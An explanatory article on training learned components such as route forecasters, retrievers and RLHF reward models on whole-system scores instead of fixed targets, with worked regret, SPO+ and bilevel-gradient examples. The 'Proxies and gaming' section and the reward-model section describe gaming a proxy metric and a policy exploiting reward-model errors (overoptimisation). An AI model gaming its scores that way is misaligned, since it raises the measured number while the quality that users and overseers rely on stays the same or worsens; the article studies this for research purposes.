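# Training learned components on the performance of the whole system instead of fixed targets

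## Two ways to score one learned part of a system

Many AI systems contain a part that learns from data separately from the rest. A navigation service has a model that forecasts travel times and a planner that uses the forecasts to choose a route. A program that answers questions from a company's files has a retriever, which searches the files for passages, and a language model, which writes an answer from the passages. Developers who train a chatbot on human judgements usually build a separate reward model, whose scores steer the chatbot's training. The forecaster, the retriever and the reward model are all *components*, meaning that something else uses their output and people care about the final result.

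Engineers usually score a learned component by comparing its output with stored reference data, such as recorded travel times, passages that annotators marked as relevant, or pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one. Such data are a *fixed target* because they stay the same while the component learns to match them. Engineers can instead use a *system score*, which measures what the whole system produces when it uses the component. Examples are how long the chosen route actually takes, whether the written answer is correct, and how good the finished chatbot is.

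*Two-stage training* fits the component to a fixed target and then puts it into the system. This saves compute, because the planner or the language model doesn't have to run while the component learns. But it assumes that better predictions will lead to better decisions, as *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) points out. This is true of perfect predictions, because a planner with the true travel times finds the fastest route. Trained models always make some errors, however, and some errors affect the planner's choice of route far more than others. *Decision-focused learning* therefore trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that an optimiser (here, the route planner) makes from its predictions.

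### Two routes, two forecasters

Suppose two routes lead to the airport. Today the first takes 10 minutes and the second takes 12. Two forecasters each predict both times, and the planner takes the route with the shorter predicted time. *Regret* is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best decision possible with full knowledge.

| | Route one | Route two | Mean squared error | Planner's choice | Regret |
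|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Forecaster A | 12.5 | 11.5 | 3.25 | Route two | 2 minutes |
| Forecaster B | 5 | 20 | 44.5 | Route one | 0 minutes |

Forecaster A is off by 2.5 minutes on one route and 0.5 minutes on the other, so its mean squared error is (6.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 3.25. Forecaster B is off by 5 and 8 minutes, so its mean squared error is (25 + 64) / 2 = 44.5. A scores much better against the fixed target, but its forecasts send the car down the slower route.

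B's large errors may make the example look contrived, but Mandi and colleagues give one in which the errors are equal. A buyer can take only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 leads to the right purchase, while predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the wrong one because it reverses the items' ranking. Each pair of predictions contains a single error of one unit.

Accurate predictions still limit regret. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial that shares its main title with the survey, proves that for problems of this type regret cannot exceed the prediction error multiplied by the size of the set of possible decisions. With two routes, that limit is the sum of the two absolute errors. It is 3 minutes for A, whose actual regret was 2 minutes, and 13 minutes for B, whose regret was zero. Very accurate forecasts therefore guarantee a good route, while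 B's forecasts guaranteed almost nothing but happened to rank the two routes correctly.

B's forecasts are also less useful for anything other than choosing a route. An app that showed the passenger B's forecast for the chosen route would give a travel time of 5 minutes for a trip that takes 10. With A, the passenger would have had a slower ride but an arrival time correct to within half a minute. Training on regret does not prevent B's kind of error, because regret depends only on which route has the lower forecast. More generally, Liu states that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged. For example, a forecaster that reported hours instead of minutes would have the same regret.

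This happens with real training methods too. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of training a predictor on a standard shortest-path problem. The model trained on squared error made predictions with a distribution close to that of the true costs, while the predictions from the three decision-focused methods had very different distributions. They consider this drift a particular danger when data are scarce. To limit it, they keep the conventionally trained forecaster and let decision-focused training adjust each of its predictions by no more than a set percentage.

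### The same trade in retrieval

Retrievers can be scored in the same two ways as the forecasters. For decades, researchers trained and tested them on topical relevance, meaning whether a passage is about the subject of the query. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to convenience, since annotators can judge relevance fairly easily, whereas usefulness depends on who is asking and why. When the reader is a language model, usefulness can be measured by running the model with the passage and grading its answer.

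The two measures can disagree widely. Salemi (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked how well human relevance labels track the quality of a whole system's answers. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, the rank correlation was only about 0.16 to 0.22 with a keyword-based retriever (1 would mean identical orderings). That is low for labels that are expensive to collect. Salemi then gave the language model each document by itself and labeled the document by the quality of the resulting answer. With these labels, the correlation rose to about 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors the new labels, because the same model and grading rule produced both the labels and the outcome. The model was also very small by current standards, at 60 million parameters.

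Forecaster B's weakness appears here too. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's usefulness to a given model as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. A passage that proves the answer therefore scores zero if the model already answers correctly without it. Each of the four language models tested did best with the passages that were useful to it and worse with passages chosen to suit another model. Passages that humans had marked as evidence were often second best for every model, so an engineer who expects to replace the language model has a reason to keep the human labels.

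### Proxies and gaming

Squared error is a *proxy* for the quality of routes, and relevance labels are a proxy for the quality of answers. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. System scores are usually proxies too, but closer to the goal. For example, the accuracy measure that Zhang, Bi and colleagues use counts a response as correct if it contains a reference answer. A retriever trained hard on that measure could raise its score by fetching passages that prompt the model to list a dozen candidate names, because only one of them has to match.

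*Gaming* means raising a proxy while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse. The word doesn't imply intention, since training keeps whatever raises the score, including a list of a dozen names. Whether a result counts as gaming depends on what the score was supposed to represent. If the forecaster's only job is to choose routes, forecaster B's zero regret isn't gaming. If the same forecasts also feed the arrival display, regret is a proxy for their usefulness, and B gets a perfect score while doing only half of its job.

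### Two meanings of "overfitting"

Critics of two-stage training sometimes say that a component "overfits to frozen targets". The phrase covers two separate faults, which call for different repairs.

One is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on the training sample and performance on fresh data from the same source. A forecaster that has memorised the effect of a burst water main on one day in March will match its training records closely but do worse in April. Testing on data held back from training reveals the gap, and statisticians have long reduced it, mainly by using more data and simpler models.

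The other is *target mismatch*, where matching the fixed target more closely no longer makes the system better. Held-out data will not reveal this if the test measures the same squared error. Liu gives a case with two routes. One always costs 1, while the other's cost varies with a condition such as the weather, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The best choice switches from one route to the other at about 1 on that scale. A least-squares fit matches the recorded costs well overall but puts the switch at 4, so it chooses the wrong route everywhere in between. A visibly worse fit puts the switch in the right place. Cases like this arise when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that the family of models on offer does not include the true relationship, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. More data need not help, because it may only give a more precise estimate of the wrong line.

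A system score addresses target mismatch directly, because it counts only the errors that change the outcome. It may well make the generalisation gap worse. Suppose the records cover ten mornings and route one was faster on all of them. Squared error can still tell forecasters apart, since each morning supplies two travel times to match. Regret cannot: every forecaster that ranks route one first on those mornings scores zero, whether it predicts 10 and 12, or 5 and 20, or 11.9 and 12. A forecaster of the last kind may flip to the wrong route at the first drizzle, and nothing in the ten mornings steered training away from it. (Regret also changes only in jumps, when the ranking flips, so practitioners often train on smoother substitutes known as surrogate losses.)

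Liu describes the general tradeoff similarly. Turning predictions into decisions filters out much of the information in the data, which helps a misspecified model fit what matters but slows learning when the model family includes the true model. Scoring the whole system also still requires stored data. Computing regret requires the true travel times, and grading an answer usually requires a reference answer, so a component can overfit to a finite set of those too.

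### Reward models and the two frozen objects

In reinforcement learning, a model called the *policy* produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers usually fit one to people's choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

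*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to generate answers that the reward model scores more highly. Lambert calls this reward signal "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, some of which don't use a learned reward when a program can check the answer.

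The middle step usually works as follows, in the account of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks one. The reward model R gives each answer a number, and training adjusts R so that the numbers account for the choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

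P(answer 1 preferred to answer 0) = σ(R(answer 1) − R(answer 0)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

People should prefer either answer equally often when the two rewards are equal, and the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time when its reward is 2 higher. When developers later train the policy on R, they normally subtract a penalty from it that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

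In this pipeline, the reward model is trained on a fixed set of preference labels for answers that the starting model wrote. It then stays fixed while the policy learns from its scores. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so their effect goes beyond lowering the reward model's own accuracy.

Ackermann and colleagues describe how, as training proceeds, the policy's answers grow less like those in the preference data and the reward model becomes inaccurate on them. Its scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stalls or falls, an effect known as overoptimisation. More labels on the starting model's answers will not necessarily help. They show that even with unlimited data of that kind, the reward model that best fits the starting model's answers is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's answers. This is target mismatch again,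 and it also stems from misspecification, because no available reward model reproduces human judgement exactly.

A reward model can be more or less frozen, though. Refitting it after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it at intervals. They use the old preference pairs but give more weight to those the current policy is more likely to write. Developers can also collect new preference data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which people judge new answers during training.

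A true system score for a reward model would be the quality of the policy it produces. Each measurement takes a full training run and a judge who had no part in the training. Developers more often report *preference accuracy*, how often the model ranks held-out pairs as the labels do. This is a fixed-target measure, so it is open to the same doubt as forecaster A's squared error.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

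Proofs can show when a fixed target is enough and when a system score must do better, given assumptions such as a correctly specified model. An engineer needs other evidence to determine whether a particular forecaster meets those assumptions.

Controlled experiments suit the question well because the experimenter knows the true travel times and can compute regret exactly. Researchers who study reward models get a similar advantage by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Ackermann and colleagues credit this set-up to 2023 work by Gao and others. The results apply to people only to the extent that the gold model's scores reflect human preferences.

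Field trials take place in real conditions and measure outcomes that people care about. They rarely measure regret, because if a car takes one road, there is no record of how long the same trip would have taken on the other.

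## How the system's score is turned into a training signal

Most learned components train by gradient descent. For each number in the component, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly, and training moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For squared error, the gradient is easy to find because it is proportional to the errors. In the two-route example, forecaster A predicted 12.5 and 11.5 minutes for true times of 10 and 12, so training slightly lowers the first forecast and slightly raises the second.

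A system score is harder to train on than a fixed target because the forecasts affect travel time only through the planner. Engineers can turn the score into a training signal for the forecasting model in several ways, which differ in how much computation and what data they need.

### Differentiating through the planner

The direct method is the chain rule. If θ stands for the forecaster's parameters, ĉ for its forecasts, w for the planner's decision and L for the loss, then

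dL/dθ = dL/dw · dw/dĉ · dĉ/dθ.

The first factor is how the loss depends on the decision, and the last is computed as in ordinary neural-network training. The middle factor, how the decision changes when a forecast changes slightly, is the problem. Forecaster A predicts that route one will take a minute longer than route two. If its forecast for route one drops by half a minute, the planner still takes route two and the trip still takes 12 minutes. The middle factor is zero, so the product is zero too. Where the forecasts tie, the decision jumps and the derivative does not exist.

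Mandi and colleagues explain that the gradient is also zero almost everywhere in every linear program, a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. Such a problem always has a best solution at one of finitely many corners of the set of allowed decisions, and a small change in the forecasts almost never moves the solution to another corner.

Some planners respond smoothly to changes in their inputs. For example, an investment program that balances return against risk shifts its holdings slightly when a forecast shifts slightly. Engineers can then differentiate the equations that the best solution must satisfy and solve a linear system to get the derivative of that solution with respect to the planner's inputs. They can also record every step of the solver and differentiate through all of them, which takes considerable memory.

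For a planner that picks corners, a common fix is to smooth the problem during training. Suppose the planner can split trips between the two routes and minimises the predicted time plus the sum of the squared shares. With A's forecasts, it sends 25% of trips down route one, and the true average time is 11.5 minutes. If the first forecast falls by a minute, the split becomes even and the average falls to 11, so training has a gradient to use. If the squared term has only a quarter of the weight, the planner sends every trip down route two again and the gradient returns to zero. More smoothing gives a more useful gradient, but for a problem that is less like the real one. Engineers drop the smoothing term once training is over.

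Random noise can also smooth the planner's decisions, without any access to the solver's workings. The engineer adds noise to the forecasts, runs the planner many times and averages the decisions, which gives an average that changes smoothly with the forecasts. Mandi and colleagues note that small amounts of noise make the gradient estimate unstable, so this method also involves a trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. A related method runs the planner only twice, once on the forecasts and once on forecasts shifted by a multiple of the true costs, and uses the difference between the two decisions as the gradient. With a multiple of 1, A's shifted forecasts are 22.5 and 23.5, the planner switches to route one, and training lowers the first forecast and raises the second. With a multiple of 0.1, the planner doesn't switch and the gradient is zero.

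All of these methods have to solve the planning problem for every training example on every pass through the data. That takes little time for a small road map but can rule the approach out for hard scheduling problems.

### A surrogate loss

Instead of repairing the gradient of regret, one can replace regret with a loss that has a useful gradient everywhere it matters. The best-known replacement is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed for problems whose cost is linear in the predicted quantities. For a minimisation problem with true costs c,

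SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c).

Here w ranges over the allowed decisions, c·w is the true cost of a decision, ĉ·w is its predicted cost, and w\*(c) is the decision that is best under the true costs.

For forecaster A, the bracket is 10 − 25 = −15 for route one and 12 − 23 = −11 for route two, so the maximum is −11. Route one is truly best, so the remaining terms are 25 and 10. The loss is −11 + 25 − 10 = 4, while the regret is 2. For forecaster B, which predicted 5 and 20, the bracket is 0 for route one and −28 for route two, so the loss is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0.

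SPO+ is never smaller than regret, so reducing it also limits regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas derive it through successive upper bounds. The last one replaces the lowest predicted cost (11.5 for A) with the predicted cost of the route that is actually best (12.5). That one-minute difference is doubled in the loss and accounts for the whole gap between A's loss and its regret.

The loss is also convex in the forecasts, which means that gradient descent on the forecasts cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It has corners, where a *subgradient* takes the place of the gradient:

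2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c)).

For A, 2ĉ − c is (15, 11), under which the planner would take route two. Writing route one as (1, 0) and route two as (0, 1), the subgradient is 2((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2). Training therefore lowers the first forecast and raises the second by the same amount. A step of half that size gives forecasts of 11.5 and 12.5, which put the routes in the right order and bring the loss to zero. (Mandi and colleagues print the subgradient without the leading 2, which only changes the step size.)

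With two routes, SPO+ reaches zero only when the forecast time for the faster route is shorter by at least one minute, half the true gap. The fragile forecaster that predicted 11.9 and 12 minutes had zero regret, but its SPO+ loss is 1.8, so training would keep pushing its forecasts apart. The required gap is the same idea as the margin in a support vector machine, an older method for sorting items into two classes. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ becomes that method's loss when the decision is a choice between two class labels. They use the same special case to show that minimising regret itself can be computationally intractable.

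They also had to define regret so that a forecaster couldn't get a perfect score by predicting zero for every route. That prediction makes all routes tie, so it would score perfectly if the scorer broke ties in the forecaster's favour. Their definition instead uses the worst of the tied decisions.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss also has the lowest expected regret. The proof assumes that the costs vary continuously over all values and symmetrically around their mean, and that the mean costs have a single best decision. Travel times tend to violate the symmetry assumption because they have a long tail of very bad days. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) bound the excess regret that can result from a given excess SPO+ loss. Their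 bounds are much stronger when the set of allowed decisions has a curved boundary than when it has flat faces and corners.

Planners that hedge against forecast errors need a different surrogate loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) proposes one and proves that the average gap between it and the true loss grows only with the square root of the problem's dimension, but notes that hedging may weaken the relationship between the two losses.

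Like regret, SPO+ requires the true costs of all the options. It also requires only one call to the planner per example per pass, because w\*(c) can be computed once and stored. Mandi and colleagues describe earlier tests in which training on an easier version of an integer problem, one that allows fractional decisions, reached about the same regret in much less time. Another method reduces the number of calls by storing past solutions and calling the planner for only a random fraction of the examples.

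### Learning from scored trials

Sometimes nobody can differentiate the system or list the costs of all the options. A retriever may feed a language model that its developers can reach only through a paid service, and all they see is whether the final answer was right. They can then treat the retriever as a reinforcement learner whose reward is the system score. The component must choose its outputs partly at random, with probabilities it can compute. If π(a) is the probability of output a and S(a) is the resulting score, then

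gradient of the expected score = average of S(a) × (gradient of log π(a)).

The *score-function gradient* raises the probability of outputs that scored well, using the rest of the system only as a black box that returns a number.

The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose a component picks route one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the parameter θ is 0, so both routes are equally likely. The gradient of the log probability is then +0.5 when it picks route one and −0.5 when it picks route two. If the score is minus the travel time, a trip on route one gives an estimate of −10 × 0.5 = −5, and a trip on route two gives −12 × −0.5 = +6. Their average is +0.5, which correctly favours route one. But the estimate from any single trip is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and on average half of the trips give an estimate with the wrong sign.

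Subtracting a typical score, called a baseline, from each trip's score doesn't change the average estimate and can remove much of the noise. With a baseline of −11, the two trips' scores become +1 and −1, and both give an estimate of +0.5. The noise doesn't cancel this completely in real cases. A component that forecasts forty roads gets one score for the whole trip, so it may take many trips to work out which forecast improved the score.

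When an output involves a series of steps, the score must also include what happens later. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt et al., 2026) uses a version of the formula that adds an estimate of future rewards to the immediate reward. The method learns this estimate alongside the policy, an approach called actor-critic.

Scored trials need less information than SPO+ because they never use the travel time on the other road. But the component has to try options that it currently rates as worse, and each trial requires a full run of the system.

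### When the component trains another model

Scoring a reward model by the policy it produces means asking how the *trained* policy would change if the reward model changed slightly. This is *bilevel optimisation*, in which an outer problem's score depends on the solution of an inner training problem. Let x be the reward model's parameters, J(x, π) the reward that the inner training maximises, π\*(x) the policy it arrives at, and f(x, π) the outer loss, such as human dissatisfaction with the policy's answers. The gradient of the outer loss with respect to x, known as the hypergradient, is

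∇ₓf − ∇²ₓπJ · (∇²ππJ)⁻¹ · ∇πf, evaluated at π = π\*(x).

The first factor of the product, ∇²ₓπJ, is how a change in the reward model changes the slope of the inner objective J with respect to the policy. The second is the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the policy, which describes how sharply J curves around its peak. The last factor, ∇πf, is how the outer loss changes with the policy.

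Suppose x and π are single numbers. If J = xπ − π², inner training arrives at π\* = x/2, so raising x by one moves the policy by half a unit. If J = xπ − 0.05π², the peak is much flatter and the same change moves the policy by 10 units. The inverse Hessian accounts for this difference by converting a change in the inner objective's gradient into a change in the position of its peak. Now suppose the outer loss is ½(π − 3)² and the inner objective is the first one, with x = 2. The policy is then 1, the Hessian is −2, and the outer loss has derivative −2 with respect to π, so the hypergradient is 0 − 1 × (−½) × (−2) = −1. Raising x would therefore reduce the outer loss.

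For a policy with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. Nobody can store such a matrix, let alone invert it. Zeng and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning even estimating second derivatives from sampled behaviour is prohibitively expensive. They use a first-order method, developed by earlier researchers for bilevel problems in general, that trains two policies. One maximises the reward as usual. The other, πₖ, minimises the outer loss plus a penalty of k times its shortfall in reward. The hypergradient is then approximately

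∇ₓf(x, πₖ) + k(∇ₓJ(x, π\*) − ∇ₓJ(x, πₖ)).

The formula compares how the reward model scores an ordinary policy with how it scores one shifted slightly towards what the outer loss favours, and it contains no second derivatives. In the one-number case, it gives −0.909 with k = 5 and −0.990 with k = 50, while the exact value is −1. A larger k makes the result more accurate but also multiplies any sampling noise in the difference between the two nearly identical policies.

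Many earlier methods retrain the policy almost completely before each change to the reward model. Zeng and colleagues update everything at once, with larger steps for the policies than for the reward model. They prove that this reaches a point where the hypergradient is zero, though the reward model at that point may not be the best one. The guarantee is also weak in practice, because halving the permitted error (the squared size of the hypergradient) multiplies the bound on the number of samples by about 1,000. If the inner training keeps a fixed bonus for randomness, the factor is only 8, but the method then solves a somewhat different problem.

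### What regret keeps of the squared-error gradient

A route planner is also an inner problem, so the inverse Hessian appears there too. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, show that for planners it leads to a simple result: the gradient of regret is the squared-error gradient with the parts that cannot affect the decision removed. In symbols,

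gradient of regret = P(ĉ − c), where P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Gᵀ(GH⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹GH⁻¹.

H is the Hessian of the planner's objective, and G lists the constraints that currently bind. The matrix P rescales the forecast errors by the curvature, then removes the parts that lie in directions blocked by the constraints.

In the smoothed two-route problem, the binding constraint is that the shares add up to one. Forecaster A's errors of +2.5 and −0.5 consist of a common error of +1 on both routes and a remainder of +1.5 and −1.5. Making both forecasts a minute too long cannot change the shares, so P removes the common error. It halves the remainder because the curvature is 2, which leaves (0.75, −0.75). This calculation counts the smoothing term as part of the cost. Squared error would also penalize the common error, which matters to the passenger's arrival display but not to the planner.

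The result holds if the planner's objective curves upwards in every direction, no binding constraint duplicates others, and relaxing any binding constraint would lower the objective's minimum value. The set of binding constraints must also stay the same under small changes in the forecasts. A linear program fails the first condition. At a corner, the constraints also block every direction, so P removes the entire error and the gradient is zero, as before.

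Lee and colleagues' training method, PEAR, therefore adds quadratic smoothing to linear programs. To help training across flat regions, it also adds back a small amount of the discarded error, in proportion to the size of the regret gradient. This addition is zero where the regret gradient is exactly zero, so it doesn't help there.

PEAR solves one linear system instead of differentiating through the solver, and the size of that system depends on the number of binding constraints. On a standard shortest-path test with 40 roads, PEAR took about 24 to 38 seconds to train, compared with 42 to 49 for SPO+ and under 10 for squared error. In the setting with the most nonlinear costs, regret was 4.2% of the best possible cost for PEAR, 4.4% for SPO+ and 15.4% for squared error. The difference between PEAR and SPO+ is well within the variation between runs.

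However, the constraints determine which prediction errors the decision can ignore, so changing them can make those errors matter. Lee and colleagues trained forecasters for trips across the grid in one direction and tested them on trips in another. In the new direction, squared error had the lowest regret, at 14.0%, while PEAR rose to 21.4% and SPO+ to 43.4%. Squared error also did best when a portfolio planner was newly allowed to bet against shares. PEAR did better when the capacity shrank in a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits. An engineer who expects the constraints to change therefore has a reason to keep in the training signal some of the error that PEAR discards.

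### Weighting the two losses

The simplest way to keep it is to train on a mixture,

(1 − α) × squared error + α × system loss,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 and the system loss can be SPO+ or another usable stand-in for regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest such a combination after an experiment with two roads and 20 data points. They fitted a straight line to each road's cost and, as in Liu's example, regret depended only on where the predicted costs crossed. A mixture can choose, among the many pairs that cross in the right place, one that also follows the data.

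Forecaster B's SPO+ loss is zero, so only the squared-error part changes its forecasts, moving them from 5 and 20 towards 10 and 12. The choice of route stays correct throughout. For forecaster A, both parts lower the first forecast and raise the second.

The effect of a given weight depends on the units. With times in minutes, B scores better than A on the mixture only if α is above about 0.91, because B's squared error is so large. In hours, squared error shrinks by a factor of 3,600 and SPO+ by only 60, so B scores better once α passes about 0.15. A weight that worked in one project is therefore a poor guide to the next unless both losses are on comparable scales. Yang and colleagues' cap on how far decision-focused training may move each forecast avoids this problem because a percentage doesn't depend on the units.

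### Choosing among finished candidates

The system score can also be used only after training, to choose among several trained components. Engineers train each component on the fixed target, perhaps with different input data, model sizes or random starting points. They then run the whole system with each candidate i on held-out examples and keep the one with the lowest system loss L(i). This requires no gradient, no smoothing and no access to the system's workings, and it takes one evaluation of the system per candidate. The same procedure can set the weight α in a mixture.

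A mild form of this, using the system's score only to decide when to stop training, is already common. In Lee and colleagues' shortest-path and knapsack experiments, the score was regret on validation data, and training stopped when it no longer improved. This applied even to the forecaster trained on squared error, whose gradients came only from the fixed target.

Of all these methods, selection puts the least optimisation pressure on the score. Choosing one of eight candidates passes at most three bits of information from the score to the component, while gradient training can adjust every parameter thousands of times. A candidate can benefit from a flaw in the score only if it already had a trait that the flaw rewards. The winner's score can still be too high, though. If 20 candidates are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the top score will be too high by nearly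 two standard errors on average, so it needs checking on fresh data.

The same restraint limits what selection can achieve. In Liu's example of a straight line fitted to a curved cost, more candidates of the same kind would all switch between routes at nearly the same wrong point, so selecting by system score would not find a better one.

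## Theory of when fixed targets suffice and when the system's score does better

Most of the theoretical results depend on whether the component's model family contains the true relationship. If it does and there is enough data, fitting the fixed target usually leads to better decisions than training on decision quality. If it doesn't, training on decision quality usually does better, and an example with five data points can show why.

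### A straight line through five cases

Suppose a company decides case by case whether to act, and the gain from acting depends on a single number x. In its five past cases, acting lost 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and gained 1 at x = 2, 3 and 20. The company fits a straight line to these gains and acts wherever the line is above zero.

| x | True gain | Least-squares line | Line x − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
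| 0 | −1 | −0.15 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.20 | 18.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 3.53 | 307.25 |
| Total gain from decisions | | 2 | 3 |

The least-squares line crosses zero near x = 2.23, so the company doesn't act at x = 2 and misses a gain of 1. The line x − 1.5 decides every case correctly, although its squared error is 87 times as large. Nearly all of that error comes from the case at x = 20.

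The true gain jumps from −1 to 1 and stays there, so no straight line can fit it exactly. The case at x = 20 flattens the least-squares line and moves its crossing point to the right. A thousand copies of each case would produce the same line, but a step function fitted by least squares could match all five cases perfectly.

The line 0.067x − 0.13 also decides all five cases correctly, and it has a smaller squared error than x − 1.5. It crosses zero at about 1.94, and its squared error is 3.534, compared with 3.532 for least squares. A mixture of squared error and decision loss would therefore be lower for such a line than for x − 1.5.

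### When the model is correct

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of using records to make decisions. Estimate-then-optimise, a form of two-stage training, first fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the records most probable. It then takes the best decision under that model. The integrated method uses the same model family but chooses the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the records. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have performed best on the records.

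They prove that if the family contains the true distribution, the two-stage method does best in large samples and the integrated method does at least as well as the one without a model. The result covers more than average regret, since the two-stage method is no more likely than the integrated method to exceed any given level of regret.

The proof relies on costs changing very little near the best decision, so regret grows with the square of the error in the parameters. When the family is correct, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error variance in large samples, by the Cramér-Rao bound.

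For example, suppose a shop orders stock each morning and loses the same amount for every unit left over and every unit short, and that demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units and an unknown centre. The best order is the median of demand. The two-stage method sets the order to the average of past demand, while the other two set it to the median. Both approach the best order as records accumulate, but the variance of the median is about 57% larger. After 100 days of records, the expected regret is about 0.040 units a day with the average and 0.063 with the median.

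If demand is skewed so that its true mean is 1 unit above its median, the average of past demand approaches the wrong order quantity, however many days the shop records. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove more generally that when the model is misspecified, the two-stage method's regret settles at a level at least as high as the integrated method's, while sample average approximation's regret falls to zero.

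The difference between the two regrets shrinks towards zero in the long run if the model is correct, because both regrets do, but it can persist indefinitely if the model is wrong.

### Why full labels help

The two-stage method can have a larger advantage when costs are linear, as in route planning. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) begins with a choice between two options. One costs x on average and the other −x, where x is known and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best choice therefore switches at x = 0. Each record gives x and the first option's cost, which includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model for this option's average cost has the right form, x − θ, and only the switching point θ is unknown.

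With n records, least squares has an expected regret of 1/(2n). In simulations by Hu and colleagues with 32 to 2,048 records, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n under two-stage training and to 1/n^(2/3) when they chose θ by the cost of the resulting decisions. At those rates, a thousand times as much data would cut regret by a factor of 1,000 with two-stage training and 100 with the other method.

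The difference comes from how much each record contributes. Under least squares, every record shifts the estimate of θ, even one at x = 0.9, because the model relates costs there to costs at the switching point. A record affects the decision cost only through the option the model picks for it, so only the records between x = 0 and x = 0.05, about 2.5% of the data, matter when we compare switching at those two values.

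A full label thus carries more information per example than the quality of one decision. But the extra information helps only if the model correctly relates distant cases to those near the switching point. In the five-case example, least squares also used a distant record, at x = 20, but the assumed relationship was wrong.

Hu and colleagues extend the comparison to any planning problem with linear costs and constraints. They use a number α to describe how rare near-ties are: the chance that the best option beats the next best by less than δ must shrink at least as fast as δ^α. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bounds on regret are proportional to

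n^(−(1+α)/2) for two-stage training, and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for training on decision cost.

The two-option example has α = 1. With no limit on near-ties, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√n, so worst-case analysis shows no difference between the methods.

These results assume a correct model, fully recorded costs, and training that finds the parameters with the lowest decision cost. Engineers usually have to minimize a surrogate such as SPO+ instead. Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee for SPO+ also requires a correct model, and in that case they expect two-stage training to do better.

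They also ran a shortest-path test, in which SPO+ beat least squares only when both used a straight-line model that was wrong. Least squares did better with the correct model and with a flexible one that could approximate many curves. (The flexible version of SPO+ was so slow that they switched to a rougher training method above 500 records, which may explain part of its deficit.)

### Models that are slightly wrong

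Almost every model is wrong to some degree. Taken literally, the 2023 theorems imply that even the smallest error in the model reverses the ranking once there are unlimited data. A result for unlimited data is of little help to a shop with only 100 days of records.

The shop example shows what happens in between. If demand is close to a bell curve, the average of past demand gives lower regret as long as the number of days is below roughly

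0.57 × (standard deviation / gap between mean and median)².

With a standard deviation of 10 and a gap of 1 unit, the two methods perform equally well at about 57 days. After 1,000 days, regret is about 0.044 units a day with the average and 0.006 with the median. If the gap were only 0.1 units, the average would remain the better choice for more than 15 years.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies the same transition in general, with bounds that hold for finite samples. It shows that the integrated method is less prone to high regret when the model is substantially wrong. When the model is nearly correct, the two-stage method can still be safer because it produces very large regrets less often.

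Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the model's error with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. The two-stage method has the lowest regret when the model's error is much smaller than the noise, and sample average approximation has the lowest regret when the error is much larger. When the two are about the same size, no method is always best. In that case, the two-stage method has the lowest variance and the largest bias, sample average approximation has the highest variance and the smallest bias, and the integrated method is in between on both.

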